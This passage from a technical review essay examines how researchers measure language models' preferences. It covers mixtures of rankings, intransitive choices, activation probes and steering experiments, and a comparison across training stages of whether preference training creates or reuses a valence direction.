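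In eight of the 28 cases, the fit uses only one ranking, but the choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, OLMo's excess shortfall on half-lives is 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest, but its effective number of rankings is 1.0. Those violations must have a source other than a mixture of rankings, such as noise that is correlated between similar items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from multiple rankings.

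Several rankings also don't imply several sets of values, because they appear even on questions with a correct answer. When DeepSeek ranks a list of US cities by size, two of its rankings put Denver third, while its most common ranking puts it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement over values.

The mixtures have some support because, in most cases, they predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on the runaway car and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though the fit found three or more rankings for several models there. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if their choices came from several rankings, and make no claim about mechanism.

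### How both findings can be true

The two studies used different models and different kinds of choice, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both could be right even about the same choices, because a probe trained on one fitted utility can't detect anything that the utility leaves out. Fitting utilities to the symmetrical two-thirds cycle, for example, gives three equal values, so a probe that predicts them perfectly still misses the cycle.

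As *Do bots feel bad?* describes, Richard Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. The fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of choices, and probes trained on the activations of 12 models predicted 82.9%. These results leave open whether the choices they failed to predict were random or followed another pattern.

Gemma's preferences may involve more than one direction. After finding the main one, Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. Across a range of personas, the second direction predicted utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

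A more direct test would try to predict the leftover choices from activations. For each pair, the researcher would average the model's log-odds over both orders to get $\ell_{AB}$, fit a single score $s$, and calculate the remainder:

$$e_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - (s_A - s_B)$$

The remainder should first be similar in two separate halves of the data, ideally with different wordings. If it isn't, it is probably noise or an effect of the prompt, and there is nothing stable to look for in the activations.

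A linear difference probe can't predict the remainder, because its outputs always sum to zero around a loop. A suitable alternative is $h_A^\top K h_B$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ come from separate prompts and $K$ is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping the items reverses the sign of the result. The general preference model uses the same kind of product to represent cycles. Since $K$ could contain millions of numbers, the researcher would need to restrict it to a few patterns and test it on items absent from training. The probe should also outperform the same method applied to a text encoder.

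One could instead use activations from a prompt containing both options, but success at the last layer would prove little because those activations directly determine the answer.

The right test also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When a model answers immediately, repeating the same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding, and chance enters only when the system samples the answer. Such a model can't be drawing a different ranking internally before each answer. If a model reasons first, its ranking can vary between attempts because the words it samples early on affect everything that follows. A researcher could then check whether activations partway through an attempt predict which ranking the answer will fit.

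### Prediction, control and use

A model can represent information clearly without acting on it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe distinguished the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The average difference between the two groups' activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse even less often.

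The paper emphasizes that a direction for detecting invented things and a direction for refusing to answer have a cosine similarity of only 0.12 (0.12 to 0.20 across four models). But the researchers built both directions from the output vectors of hand-picked words, and the two word lists overlap. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favour of one and against the other. If the vectors of different words were equally long and perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. The failed steering is therefore much better evidence of a gap between detection and control than the low cosine similarity is.

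Gilg and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen-3.5-122B. At one layer, the probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946, compared with 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. Yet steering changed Qwen's probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Steering up to 40 times as strongly raised this change to at most 0.17. The experiment used only ten pairs, and Qwen may need a different steering method because it sends each token through only some parts of the network.

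Steering along the direction works in Gemma, but the direction doesn't seem to be necessary for the model's choices. Removing it from every token left Gemma's usual choice unchanged on 98–99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering was most effective. Removing a random direction disrupted choices more, leaving 75–97% unchanged. The model may carry the same information along other directions. After several rounds of removing a direction and training a new probe, the probes still predicted utilities well on familiar topics, though not on new ones. Removing one direction out of 5,376 is also a small change. A stronger test would remove every direction that helps predict utilities and compare the effect with removing the same number of random directions.

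Another experiment gives better evidence about how Gemma normally chooses. Gilg and colleagues showed it the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of about 9,600 cases. Copying at a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34 and had almost no effect before layer 25 or from layer 35 on.

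In a smaller sample, copying the activation reversed 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The activation must therefore have carried information about which position to choose, as well as a preference for a task. The experiment shows that Gemma's choice passes through this token, but not that the choice depends on the probe's direction there.

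### Did preference training create the direction?

Gilg and colleagues studied models that had already been through post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained base model into an assistant. Their results therefore can't show when the direction appeared. Finding out requires comparing earlier and later versions of the same model.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made a closely related comparison using OLMo-2-32B, whose developers released a version from each training stage. They calculated a direction for *valence*, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, by subtracting the model's average activations on passages about states such as dread from those on passages about states such as contentment. They then had the model read descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and steered it by adding the direction to its activations during only one description.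 Next, they turned steering off and asked which zone the model would like to continue in. The steered and unsteered runs used the same text, so any difference in the answers came from activations stored while the model read the descriptions.

The valence direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 between any two versions of the model. Its effect on choices was small in the base model, grew somewhat after the model learned to imitate example answers, and reached nearly its final size after DPO. Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO taught the model to make choices using a representation it already had.

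It is plausible that DPO links the model's choices to valence, but Berg and Kaiser measured the effect in log-odds, which preference training can increase generally. DPO may have made all of the model's choices more decisive without linking them to valence in particular. Berg and Kaiser also tested finished models with directions such as large versus small, and repeating this test at every training stage would help separate the two explanations. They derived the valence direction from emotional passages rather than fitted utilities, so it may differ from the direction that Gilg and colleagues found. Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues steered successfully, was one of two models out of seven in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect.

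In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) also found that DPO can change activations along an existing direction. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write conversations that simulate a model guessing a hidden rule, and ran Qwen3-8B on the text. They computed the direction by subtracting Qwen's activations just before the text satisfied the rule from those just after. They then trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word from a list. The word a copy was trained to pick scored highest on this direction in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. But steering a word's activations in the prompt along the direction did not make the model choose that word more often. They think the direction represents the model's confidence in its current course, not how desirable an option is.

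Pretraining also influences a preference-trained model's values. Christian and colleagues found that some reward models built on Llama and Gemma still ranked words about achievement and relationships differently after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have helped the difference persist.

Measuring a base model's preferences directly may be difficult. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base selected the same answer option on 95–100% of questions. Utilities fitted to such answers would mostly reflect the model's tendency to choose that option.

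A researcher could avoid this problem by fitting utilities to the finished model's choices and training probes to predict them from each earlier version's activations. The base model's probe might predict well from content alone, so the researcher would need to compare it with the same text-encoder baseline, and test it under the same changes of context, as the finished model's probe. Steering the model at each stage would show when the direction began to affect choices. Training a copy on the same pairs with shuffled labels would help show whether the direction or its effect came from the preferences.
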